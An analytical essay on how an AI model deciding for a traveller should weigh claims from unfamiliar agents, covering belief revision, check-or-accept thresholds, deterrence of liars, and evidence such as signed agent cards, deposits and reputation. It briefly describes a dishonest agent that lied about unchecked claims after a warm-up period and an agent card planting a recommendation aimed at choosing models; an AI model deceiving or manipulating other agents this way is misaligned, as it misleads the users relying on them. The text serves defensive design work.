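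Standard revision also handles A's admission badly. "I was guessing about the hotel" does not contradict "the hotel is three blocks from the station", and when an input is consistent with K, the agent adds it and removes nothing. The assistant would therefore go on believing the guess. The theory resolves rebutting defeaters, always in favour of the newest claim, but has no built-in way to handle undercutting ones.

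These objections apply to using the AGM model as a theory of testimony, which it was not designed to be. The model describes how to adjust an agent's other beliefs to fit a sentence the agent has already decided to accept. An agent that hears claims from strangers must first decide whether to accept them.

### Screening the inputs

Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001) add such a step in *Credibility Limited Revision*. The agent has a set C of credible sentences. It revises its beliefs by p in the standard way if p is in C, and otherwise leaves them unchanged. They replace the success postulate with a weaker condition, relative success, which requires the agent either to accept the input or to keep the beliefs it had.

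Screening could represent either stance, depending on what C contains. Hansson and colleagues treat the requirement that an agent accept every input consistent with its beliefs as optional. *Context-Based Belief Revision* (Schwind 2025) starts from a later version that includes it. With this requirement, screening amounts to the default rule with rebutting defeaters only, so Sam would have to accept the alien diary because nothing he believes contradicts it. Without the requirement, C can be as small as a strict reductionist would like.

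However, whether a sentence is in C doesn't depend on who says it. If "the last train leaves at 22:00" is in C, the assistant accepts it from both the railway's agent and B. This reflects a listener's judgement of how plausible a claim is, but not of how reliable the speaker is.

Schwind focuses on how context can make a claim credible. For example, Alice believes that her colleague Bob had lunch in the cafeteria. Someone tells her that he had lunch with the prime minister instead, and she doesn't believe it. If she also hears that the prime minister visited the institute that day, she may believe both claims. Earlier versions of credibility-limited revision rule this out because they require everything that follows from a credible sentence to be credible by itself, a requirement that Schwind drops.

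This is realistic, but it could be risky for an agent that hears both claims from one source. The two claims together cannot be more probable than the lunch alone, and a liar can easily invent a visit to go with the lunch. The visit gives Alice a good reason to believe the story only if she has independent reason to believe the visit happened.

Hunter (2014), in *Belief Revision and Trust*, screens by speaker and subject. A doctor tells a patient that he has a throat infection and that the diamond in his necklace is fake. The patient had thought that he was well and the diamond was real. He trusts the doctor to tell sick people from healthy ones, but not real diamonds from fakes. Hunter represents this by grouping together the situations that the patient does not trust the doctor to tell apart:

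1. The doctor's statement describes one situation, in which the patient is sick and the diamond is fake.
2. The doctor cannot tell this from a situation in which the patient is sick and the diamond is real, so the patient treats the statement as evidence for either.
3. Of these two, he chooses the one that fits his earlier beliefs better, and concludes that he is sick and the diamond is real.

He thus accepts half of a single statement. In the stream of messages, the same method would let the assistant believe what the railway's agent says about trains and ignore what it says about breakfast. Hunter is mainly concerned with expertise, so the method models competence. Leturc and Bonnet observe that very few logical studies of trust between agents deal with sincerity.

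At one extreme of Hunter's method, the listener does not trust the speaker to tell any situations apart, so nothing the speaker says changes the listener's beliefs. At the other, the listener trusts the speaker to tell all situations apart, and the method becomes standard revision, including the success postulate. Reductionists and non-reductionists disagree about where between these extremes to place an unfamiliar speaker. Hunter deliberately does not address how trust develops.

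*A Logical Analysis of an Information Filtering Architecture* (Li, van der Torre and Yu, 2026) comes closest to the reductionist rule. Its agent first works out which claims it would trust, given what it has heard, and then believes only what follows from claims that it has both heard and would trust. Trust can be conditional, so the agent might believe an epidemiologist about vaccines without further support, but believe her about the economic effects of lockdowns only if she has also published on them in economics journals.

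Li and colleagues show that such a filter can easily fail if a designer adds two principles that look reasonable. The first is that an agent that trusts a claim also trusts its denial, since a good judge of whether it is raining is a good judge of whether it is not. The second is that an agent that trusts a claim trusts whatever follows from it. The agent always trusts logical truths, such as "it is raining or it is not", so by the first principle it must also trust their denials, which are contradictions. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so by the second principle the agent trusts every claim, and the filter lets through any set of messages that do not contradict one another.

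If the messages contradict one another, Li and colleagues' agent believes none of them. B's false departure time would then keep the assistant from believing the correct one from the railway's agent, even though the assistant had no reason to trust B. An agent on an open network would need to filter out untrusted messages before checking the rest for contradictions.

### Accept, check or reject

In all of these schemes the agent either adds a claim or does not. But an agent that doubts a claim can often check it. It may be able to look at a map or query a database for a fraction of a penny. People can seldom check what they are told, and an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony treats the difficulty of checking speakers in ordinary conversation as part of the reason people simply accept so much.

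Whether a check is worth its cost depends on four quantities. Let r be the probability that the claim is true, b the gain from acting on it if it is true, c the loss from acting on it if it is false, and k the cost of a check that always gives the right answer. On average:

- Accepting the claim and acting on it is worth rb − (1 − r)c.
- Checking it, and acting on it only if it is true, is worth rb − k.
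- Rejecting it is worth 0.

Checking is better than rejecting when rb > k, or r > k/b. Accepting is better than checking when (1 − r)c < k, or r > 1 − k/c. If b = 10, c = 40 and k = 3, the agent should reject claims with r below 0.3, accept those with r above 0.925 and check the rest. At r = 0.5, checking is worth 2 and accepting is worth −15.

Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, test first or do nothing. Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer worked out thresholds for this choice in 1980. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* (Böttcher and Felder, 2025) gives general formulas that yield the same thresholds, 0.3 and 0.925, for a perfect test with these costs.

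Now suppose the agent loses only 2 instead of 40 from a false claim. The table gives the average value of each option, with b and k as before.

| Probability that the claim is true | Accept, if c = 40 | Accept, if c = 2 | Check | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −35 | −0.8 | −2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | −27.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −15 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 7.6 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 7.5 | 9.4 | 6.5 | 0 |

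With the smaller loss, checking is never the best option. The agent should accept any claim that has more than a one in six chance of being true, even though many of those claims are probably false. In general, checking is worthwhile for some values of r only if k is less than bc/(b + c). This limit is 8 when c = 40, but only about 1.7 when c = 2.

The default rule and the reductionist rule both ignore b, c and k. When a mistake would do little harm, as with a claim about which of two cafés is closer, the calculation usually favours accepting the claim, in line with the default rule. When a mistake would do serious harm, as with a claim about where to send a payment, it favours asking for more evidence, much as Bräuer does when the risks are high. But the reductionist rule only requires the agent not to believe the claim yet. Whether the agent should then check the claim or forget about it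 depends on b, c and k.

### When speakers adapt

So far, r has been a fixed number, but speakers may lie more often if listeners seldom check. Suppose a liar gains g when the listener believes the lie and loses l when a check exposes it. If the listener checks a share q of all claims at random, the liar gains (1 − q)g − ql per lie on average. This is zero when q = g/(g + l), and above that share the liar loses on average.

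With g = 5 and l = 20, the listener needs to check 20% of claims. If it checks only 10%, each lie still gains the liar 2.5 on average, and if it checks 30%, each lie loses the liar 2.5 on average. The checks have to be unpredictable, since a speaker that can tell which claims the listener will check can lie about the others. The dishonest agent in Abedini and colleagues' experiment did this after its warm-up period.

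The share of claims the listener must check depends heavily on l, the amount a caught liar loses. Checking about 5% is enough if l is 100, but the listener must check 83% if l is 1. If a caught liar loses nothing by returning under a new name, l is zero and the listener must check every claim, because even a 1% chance of being believed makes lying worthwhile.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 1999) analyses this problem for online communities. In its model, players meet in random pairs each round and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. If players must keep their names, they can sustain full cooperation by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. If new names are free, a cheat can come back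 as a newcomer.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement produces much more cooperation than one in which established players treat newcomers badly at first. Trusting newcomers until they do something wrong would therefore not sustain much more cooperation. Friedman and Resnick call distrust of newcomers "an inherent social cost of easy identity changes". Their players choose whether to cooperate, not whether to tell the truth, but a lie that benefits the speaker and harms the listener has much the same structure as a refusal to cooperate.

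This is a strong argument against the default rule on a network where anyone can freely take a new name. It holds even if most newcomers are honest, because trusting newcomers by default would encourage liars to keep changing names. Distrusting newcomers deters this, but honest newcomers are distrusted equally. The next section discusses other ways identity systems can discourage name changes.

Checking also has to continue after it has worked. Suppose checks on 20% of claims have made every speaker honest. Then r is close to 1, well above 0.925, and an agent that follows the thresholds will stop checking because checking now lowers its expected payoff. Speakers then gain by lying again. If speakers and listeners keep responding to each other, the only stable point is where listeners are indifferent between checking and not checking, and speakers between lying and telling the truth. At that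 point, listeners check 20% of claims, 7.5% of claims are lies, and each claim is worth 6.25 to the listener.

An agent that committed itself to checking slightly more than 20% of claims, regardless of r, would do better. If this kept every speaker honest, each claim would be worth about 9.4, the gain of 10 minus an average of about 0.6 for checking. So an agent that considers each claim separately can do worse than one that follows a fixed policy. Where many agents hear the same speakers, each would also prefer that the others do the checking.

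Even if penalties stopped all lying, honest mistakes would remain. If GPT-5.2's 16% error rate on hard exam questions applied to every claim, r would be 0.84, and an agent facing a loss of 40 should still check everything.

### Imperfect checks

Real checks sometimes pass false claims and fail true ones. Suppose a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false, and still costs 3. By Böttcher and Felder's formulas, the thresholds are then about 0.54 and 0.89 instead of 0.3 and 0.925. At r = 0.5, checking now has an expected value of −0.5, so the agent should reject the claim.

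Watching a speaker for signs of lying is also an imperfect check. With b = 10, c = 40 and the acceptance rates that Michaelian used, it would be the best option only when r was between about 0.77 and 0.86, even if it took no time or effort. Below that range the listener should reject the statement however honest the speaker seems, and above it she should accept the statement even if he seems to be lying. Fricker's monitoring would then matter only in that narrow range, unless it drew on better evidence than a speaker's manner.

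These formulas assume that the agent knows how accurate its checks are. An agent that checks one AI system's claim by asking another may easily overestimate the check's accuracy, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes.

### When the agent does not know r

For an unfamiliar source, the agent has no record from which to estimate r. If it uses Laplace's rule, it starts at 0.5, so it checks the first claim. After twelve true claims in a row, its estimate passes 0.925 and it can make only the spot checks that deter lying. But an agent that started at 0.2 would reject the first claim without checking it, learn nothing about the source, and go on rejecting its claims indefinitely.

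That would often be a mistake, because checking one claim also provides information about the speaker's later claims. Suppose a new speaker has a 25% chance of always being right and a 75% chance of always being wrong, and will send ten claims. Checking the first one loses 0.5 on average. But if that claim is true, the agent can accept the other nine without checking and gain 90. The average value of this plan is therefore 22, compared with 0 if the agent rejects all ten.

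This gives designers a reason to let agents check unfamiliar sources even when the thresholds imply rejecting them. The reason is weaker if an agent will receive only one claim from a source, or if the source can change its name after every message.

### Whether a rule that pays makes belief justified

When c = 2, it is worthwhile for the agent to act on a claim that is only 25% likely to be true. It doesn't follow that the agent should believe the claim, which is three times as likely to be false as true.

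A software agent can act on A's claim without believing it by recording that it acted on the claim and leaving the claim out of its beliefs. If it added the claim, it might draw further conclusions from it, or treat it as a defeater and reject a true statement from someone else. A larger c changes what the agent should do but not its evidence, as in the case where the traveller needs a hospital instead of a hotel.

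Default rules save effort, which is a practical reason for following them. The earlier Stanford entry raises the question of whether such a reason can also be a reason to think that a belief is well founded. Saving effort by itself seems irrelevant to whether the stranger's directions are true. It could matter indirectly, because an agent that spends less time on each claim can consider more claims and may learn more truths overall.

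The calculation can also be applied to belief alone, leaving out practical consequences, if b is the value of believing something true and c is the harm of believing something false. An agent that cannot check a claim should then believe it when r is above c/(b + c). If a false belief is four times as bad as a true one is good, this threshold is 0.8. Someone would still have to decide how bad false beliefs are compared with missed truths, and a cautious reductionist and a more trusting non-reductionist might well choose different figures. The agent would also still need a value for r, and the two disagree about whether a listener needs evidence of a speaker's reliability.

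## What an unfamiliar agent can offer as evidence

Agent A has told the traveller's assistant that the hotel is three blocks from the station. The assistant has no record of A's earlier claims, but A can send evidence about itself with this one, and engineers have designed several kinds of evidence for this purpose. Some of it concerns A's competence, and some concerns its sincerity, which for software can mean that neither the agent nor its operator is trying to mislead anyone. Some only identifies the speaker, and most of the evidence also depends on someone else's testimony.

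Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, compare six bases for trust between agents: an agent's description of itself, credentials from third parties, cryptographic proof, deposits, reputation, and technical limits on what the agent can do. They analyse published designs, report no experiments, and conclude that none of the six is enough by itself. Technical limits give a listener no reason to believe what an agent says. A program that confines A to sending messages can stop it from emptying the traveller's bank account, but A can still send her to the wrong street.

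The table covers the other five, with two kinds of cryptographic proof, signatures and attestation, on separate rows.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it bears on | Whose word it rests on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent card | What the operator claims the agent can do | Nothing, by itself | The operator's |
| Signature | Who sent a message, and that nobody has altered it | Who is speaking | Whoever links the key to a person or company |
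| Credential | That a third party has approved the agent | Competence or identity, depending on the credential | The third party's |
| Attestation | Which program produced the answer | Competence, if someone has tested that program | The chip maker's and the testers' |
| Deposit | That misconduct would cost the agent money | Mainly sincerity | Whoever rules on misconduct |
| Reputation score | How others rated the agent's earlier work | Both competence and sincerity | The raters' |

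### Cards, signatures and credentials

An agent card is a file in which an operator describes an agent's skills, how to contact it, and other details. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, operators publish the card at a standard web address, and other agents fetch and read it without any person looking at it. The card helps the assistant decide which agent to ask, but it is very weak evidence that the agent is reliable because, as Reid saw, a speaker cannot vouch for his own honesty.

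Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026), in *We Have All the Cards*, checked 36.1 million web domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people sorted them by their wording into 282 harmless cards, 27 suspicious ones and one malicious one. One of the 310 cards contained the claim that, among agents for analysing cryptocurrencies, "Einstein should be the top recommendation", which is aimed at the language models that choose between agents. The low number of malicious cards is only mildly reassuring, because nobody tested whether the agents could do what their cards claimed, and a card for an incompetent agent would have counted as harmless if its wording was polite.

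A2A also lets operators sign their cards with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed the card and that its text hasn't changed since. The signature doesn't show whether the text is true, and Guirao Aguilera and colleagues point out that a correctly signed card may still contain deceptive claims. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that the assurance exists only where agents choose to sign.

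A cryptographic key is a long number, so somebody has to vouch that it belongs to, say, the city's tourist office. King, Ramdhany and Liu (2026), in *A Trust and Authentication Framework for Cross-Domain Agent-to-Agent Communications*, propose a way to do this between organisations. Each organisation would decide which credential issuers it accepts, and each agent's identity would lead back to an operator who answers for it. Agents would treat advertised capabilities as untrusted until they had verified them "through authentication and authorisation". These checks cover who an agent is and what it may do. The framework explicitly excludes the alignment and safety of the models, so an agent could pass every check and still be wrong about a hotel. Knowing the operator is useful mainly because it lets people hold the operator responsible for errors.

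The framework is an internet draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not a standard. King and two colleagues submitted it in March 2026 without the backing of a working group, and its six months of validity ended on 16 September 2026. A parallel IETF (2026) draft describes how to apply existing identity standards to agents.

### Proof of which program is running

Some processors can run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a statement identifying the program. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) rates this hardware attestation as the strongest evidence that an agent used the model it declared, but most online language model services do not support it. The usual substitute is to run the declared model again on the same inputs and compare the outputs. This is less conclusive because, as Kadaboina explains in *Pramāṇa* (2026), commercial language models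 can give different outputs to identical inputs even on their most predictable settings.

If A proves that it runs GPT-5.2, the assistant can use test results for GPT-5.2, such as its error rate on exam questions. So attestation is evidence of competence only when combined with test results, which are further testimony unless the assistant ran the tests itself. Attestation is weaker evidence of sincerity. As Hu and Rong write, proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", and an operator can still instruct the declared model to favour hotels that pay commission.

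### Deposits

A could also put down a deposit that it forfeits if it misleads the assistant. As with spot checks, this deters A from lying if it expects to lose more than it would gain.

A deposit can also be evidence of competence. Suppose A earns £1 for each correct answer and forfeits £9 for each wrong one. Its operator makes money only if A is right more than 90% of the time, so an operator who accepts these terms presumably believes that it is. That belief is useful evidence for the assistant if the operator has tested A carefully, but a careless operator might accept the same terms and later go bankrupt.

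Someone also has to decide when A forfeits its money. In the system that Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *SoK*, a third agent, the evaluator, judges whether the work meets the agreed terms. If it does, the provider receives the payment held in escrow; otherwise, the customer gets it back. This works for tasks with no mechanical test of success, but both sides have to trust the evaluator, and an attacker who controls it can decide who gets the money. ERC-8004 and ERC-8183, the two proposed Ethereum standards for such arrangements, were still drafts with limited use in early 2026.

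Hu and Rong add that deposits do not stop an attacker who is willing to lose the money, and that large deposits favour rich operators.

### Reputation, and signs in the message itself

A reputation score summarises what other agents or people have reported about A. It is the only evidence in the table that comes directly from A's past conduct, but it is also testimony about a speaker, so a strict reductionist would want reasons to think the raters are reliable. One operator can create many raters and have them praise one another. A new agent has no ratings, and a record loses much of its value when an operator replaces the model behind an agent but keeps the name.

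The assistant could instead examine the message. *To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai et al., 2025) describes a system that does this using a model's attention, the weights it gives to the different words of its input. The paper reports that untrustworthy messages produce different patterns of attention from harmless ones. The system uses simple classifiers trained to recognise six faults: factual error, faulty logic, irrelevance, bias, unclear expression and poor writing.

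Under four kinds of attack, the system flagged between 77% and 90% of malicious messages, while two simpler methods flagged between 43% and 68%. The system also flagged 7% to 10% of the messages in runs without an attack. Suppose one message in ten is malicious, and the system flags 80% of those and 8% of the rest. Out of 100 messages, it would flag eight malicious ones and about seven harmless ones. Of the 85 or so that it let through, two would be malicious.

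This is much better than people do at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, though the tasks are very different. But several of the six faults have little to do with truth, and a short, clear, false statement about a hotel would probably show few of them. When the system had low confidence about a factual claim, it sent the claim to another model with access to Google Search, so part of its success depended on other sources.

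He and colleagues also kept records on each agent and removed any agent with more than 80% of its messages flagged over its last 20 tasks. This removed every malicious agent and no honest ones, but only after 20 tasks. An agent that lied in half its messages would probably have stayed below the limit. They tested this research prototype mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024.

### Agents that honestly overstate their abilities

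An agent can also describe itself wrongly without meaning to deceive. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal 2026) gives the example of a planning agent that hires another agent to summarise part of a contract. The second agent runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose but mixes up which party has to compensate which. It advertises the skill, returns a neat summary and gives no sign of doubt.

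Errors accumulate when agents delegate to one another, as they do when people pass on reports. If three agents in a chain are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the chain is right only about 61% of the time.

Mittal compares this to the economist George Akerlof's market for lemons, in which buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones. They pay an average price, which is too low for the sellers of good products, so those sellers leave and average quality falls. In the model, reliable agents are right 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55% of the time. An unreliable agent that passes for a reliable one gains the difference, 0.37. If advertising is free and nobody checks, both kinds publish the same advertisement and are trusted equally. No operator has a reason to pay for reliability, so accuracy across the market falls to 55%.

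A test can prevent this if taking and passing it reduces a reliable agent's payoff by less than 0.37 and an unreliable agent's by more than 0.37. Only reliable agents will then take the test, so passing it becomes evidence of competence. In a simulation with such a test, reliability stayed close to 92%.

The difference is large in a chain of five agents. Without tests, the final result is right about 5% of the time. With tests, and with a further check at each step that catches and corrects half of the remaining errors, it is right more than 80% of the time. The same formula shows how much each measure contributes:

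| Agents in the chain | No check at each step | A check that corrects half the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Right 55% of the time | 5% | 28% |
| Right 92% of the time | 66% | 82% |

So choosing better agents helps more than checking the work of bad ones, at least with these numbers. Mittal chose the numbers for illustration and ran no real language models. The calculation again assumes independent errors, which is doubtful for similar models.

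The model does not quite fit the problem because it assumes that every provider knows whether its agent is reliable and decides whether to exaggerate. A provider that sincerely overestimates its agent has not decided to exaggerate, so the prospect of a penalty won't deter it until it has lost some money. A test with known answers works in both cases because it measures the agent's competence, whatever the provider believes. The assistant should therefore prefer a test to a deposit as a guard against honest overstatement.

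Few listeners have the resources to test every agent they meet, so Mittal proposes that independent testers publish signed results. Listeners then need a reason to trust the testers. To provide one, testers should publish each test with a full transcript so that anyone can repeat it, and listeners should compare a tester's predictions with how the agents later perform for them. The regress of trust then ends in results the listener has observed directly, which is the kind of foundation Hume wanted. But a listener that has just joined the network has no such results yet. Repeating a test also reveals invented results more easily than a biased choice of questions, and some skills are hard to test repeatably.

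### What newcomers have to pay

Testing is one way for a newcomer to earn trust. Friedman and Resnick, who proved that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when people can change names freely, describe another, "paying your dues." In their game, newcomers cooperate with established players, who are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Anyone who misbehaves and returns under a new name has to go through this again, which removes the temptation to misbehave.

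The loss depends on how quickly the players change. If newcomers replace a proportion α of the players each round, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 1 − α/(2 − α), which is 0.95 when α is a tenth and 0.89 when it is a fifth. The loss would probably be larger in networks whose operators constantly create and delete agents.

Treating a newcomer badly is less efficient if it only wastes the newcomer's time than if it benefits someone else. For agents that exchange claims, it might therefore be sensible to have newcomers pay dues that fund the listener's checks on their first few statements.

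An entry fee would let everyone trust newcomers immediately, but it is hard to set at the right level. In the game, cheating once gains a player 1 point, and a player who stays for ten rounds can expect about 10 points in all. Suppose each pound is worth 1 point to a poor player and 0.01 points to a rich one. A fee has to be at least £100 to deter the rich player from cheating and rejoining, but the poor player will not pay more than about £10. A fee high enough to stop a large company from discarding agents could also keep out an honest hobbyist. Unlike fees, deposits go back to honest players, but they also require an authority to rule on misconduct.

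Friedman and Resnick prefer a system in which each person can get only one pseudonym per community. An intermediary checks who someone is and certifies the pseudonym without seeing it, much as one could sign a letter through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. Others can then rely on the pseudonym's record without learning who is behind it. For software, the limit would have to apply to operators, because one person can run thousands of agents. A new pseudonym is no evidence of competence or sincerity, but it gives its owner a reason to be honest, since a bad record would be permanent.

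### Three designs for the listener

A designer can combine these devices in different ways, depending on the network and on what the agent will do with the claims it hears.

Default acceptance works best inside a vetted network. Suppose the railway, the tourist office and the city's hotels run a shared network. They test each agent before admitting it, know who operates it and can expel it permanently. The traveller's assistant can believe what members tell it unless it finds a defeater, much as people inside a community can, on Greco's account, pass on what the community already knows. The assistant follows the non-reductionist rule and needs no evidence about any particular member, but the people who built the network have such evidence and gave the assistant that rule because of it.

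A vetted agent may repeat something it heard outside the network. Attackers may also take over a member, which is one reason to accept King and colleagues' warning that belonging to the same domain "does not imply universal trust". The default should therefore cover only what members themselves vouch for, on subjects the network has tested them on.

On an open network, where names are free and anyone can publish a card, it is better to ask for evidence first. Hu and Rong recommend this for actions that could do serious harm, and they match the evidence to the risk in four tiers. For looking up public information, a card and any available credentials are enough. Small, reversible payments require signed requests and small deposits. Actions with serious consequences require proof of what the agent did and a deposit in line with the worst possible loss. If lives are at stake, a person should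 also approve the action. Nobody has tested this proposal as a whole. It also leaves a gap for the reductionist, because most of the evidence shows who an agent is or what it stands to lose, and the listener may still need to test whether the agent knows the answer.

In the third design, the assistant stores a claim with its source and neither believes nor rejects it until it needs the claim for some action. This suits an agent that hears far more than it will ever use. If it receives 1,000 claims and acts on 20, it makes 20 checks instead of 1,000. The design also keeps true claims that a strict reductionist rule would throw away, and the source labels make bad claims easy to withdraw.

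Kadaboina has designed a format for such records. It records each claim's type (a measurement, an inference, an analogy or a citation), its source, the agent that made it and the time. A later check marks the claim as verified, rejected or unverifiable. The format treats an agent's statement about its own abilities as weakly grounded and a third party's test of them as strongly grounded. The record can include a digital fingerprint of the source, which shows whether anyone has changed the source since, but the fingerprint cannot prevent an agent from inventing a source on a website it controls. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) likewise want systems that track where information came from, so that others can show when an agent is wrong.

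Storing an unchecked claim is safe only if the claim has no influence, which is difficult to ensure with language models. He and colleagues observe that these models take in every message as context without first assessing whether it is reliable, so labelling a claim "unverified" may not stop it from affecting the next answer. A designer can keep such claims in a separate database that the model consults only after a check. The assistant also has to recognise when it is using a claim. If B reports that the hotel is full and the assistant drops the hotel from the traveller's list without saying so, it has acted on B's word, even though it has booked nothing.
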